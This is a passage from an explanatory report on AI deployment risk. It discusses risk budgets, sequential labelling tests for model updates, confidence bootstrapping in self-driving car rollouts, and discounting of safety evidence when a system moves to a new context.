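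Newer risk budgets also treat different kinds of harm separately. *RADE* (2026), a framework for choosing how to deploy language models, subtracts the cost of failures that can be priced from a system's benefits and sets separate limits on harms that cannot be priced. A company therefore cannot offset a risk of serious injury with many satisfied customers. *CENTRY* (2026) divides a risk budget among an AI system's data, hardware and models, and tracks how much each uses as evidence arrives. Organisations following it check that a use is permitted before setting a budget for it.

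Counting harms will still take a lot of work, because people have to read and label the answers. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) proposes a sequential test for whether an update made a model better, worse or no different within a set tolerance. An AI judge helps choose which answers people label, so a developer could reach a decision with fewer labels.

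Self-driving car engineers have gone furthest in tying access to evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which each stage of deployment depends on a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the chance that the cars will operate without failure for a set period. As the cars drive safely, the estimate rises and the company can put more of them on the road. Because the estimate covers only the next period, it requires far less evidence than showing that the cars will be safe forever.

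Evidence from one setting counts for less in another. In a worked example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios in one driving area counted for only about 120 in a second area, even though the second area had fewer difficult situations. The exact figure depends on the example's assumptions. AI developers also apply evidence from one setting to another, but they don't discount it. Google (2026) says it phases the global expansion of its models to allow time for safety work on different languages and regions. If an English-language stage goes well, Google should treat that as a small amount of evidence about Hindi and start the Hindi stage with a small number of users.
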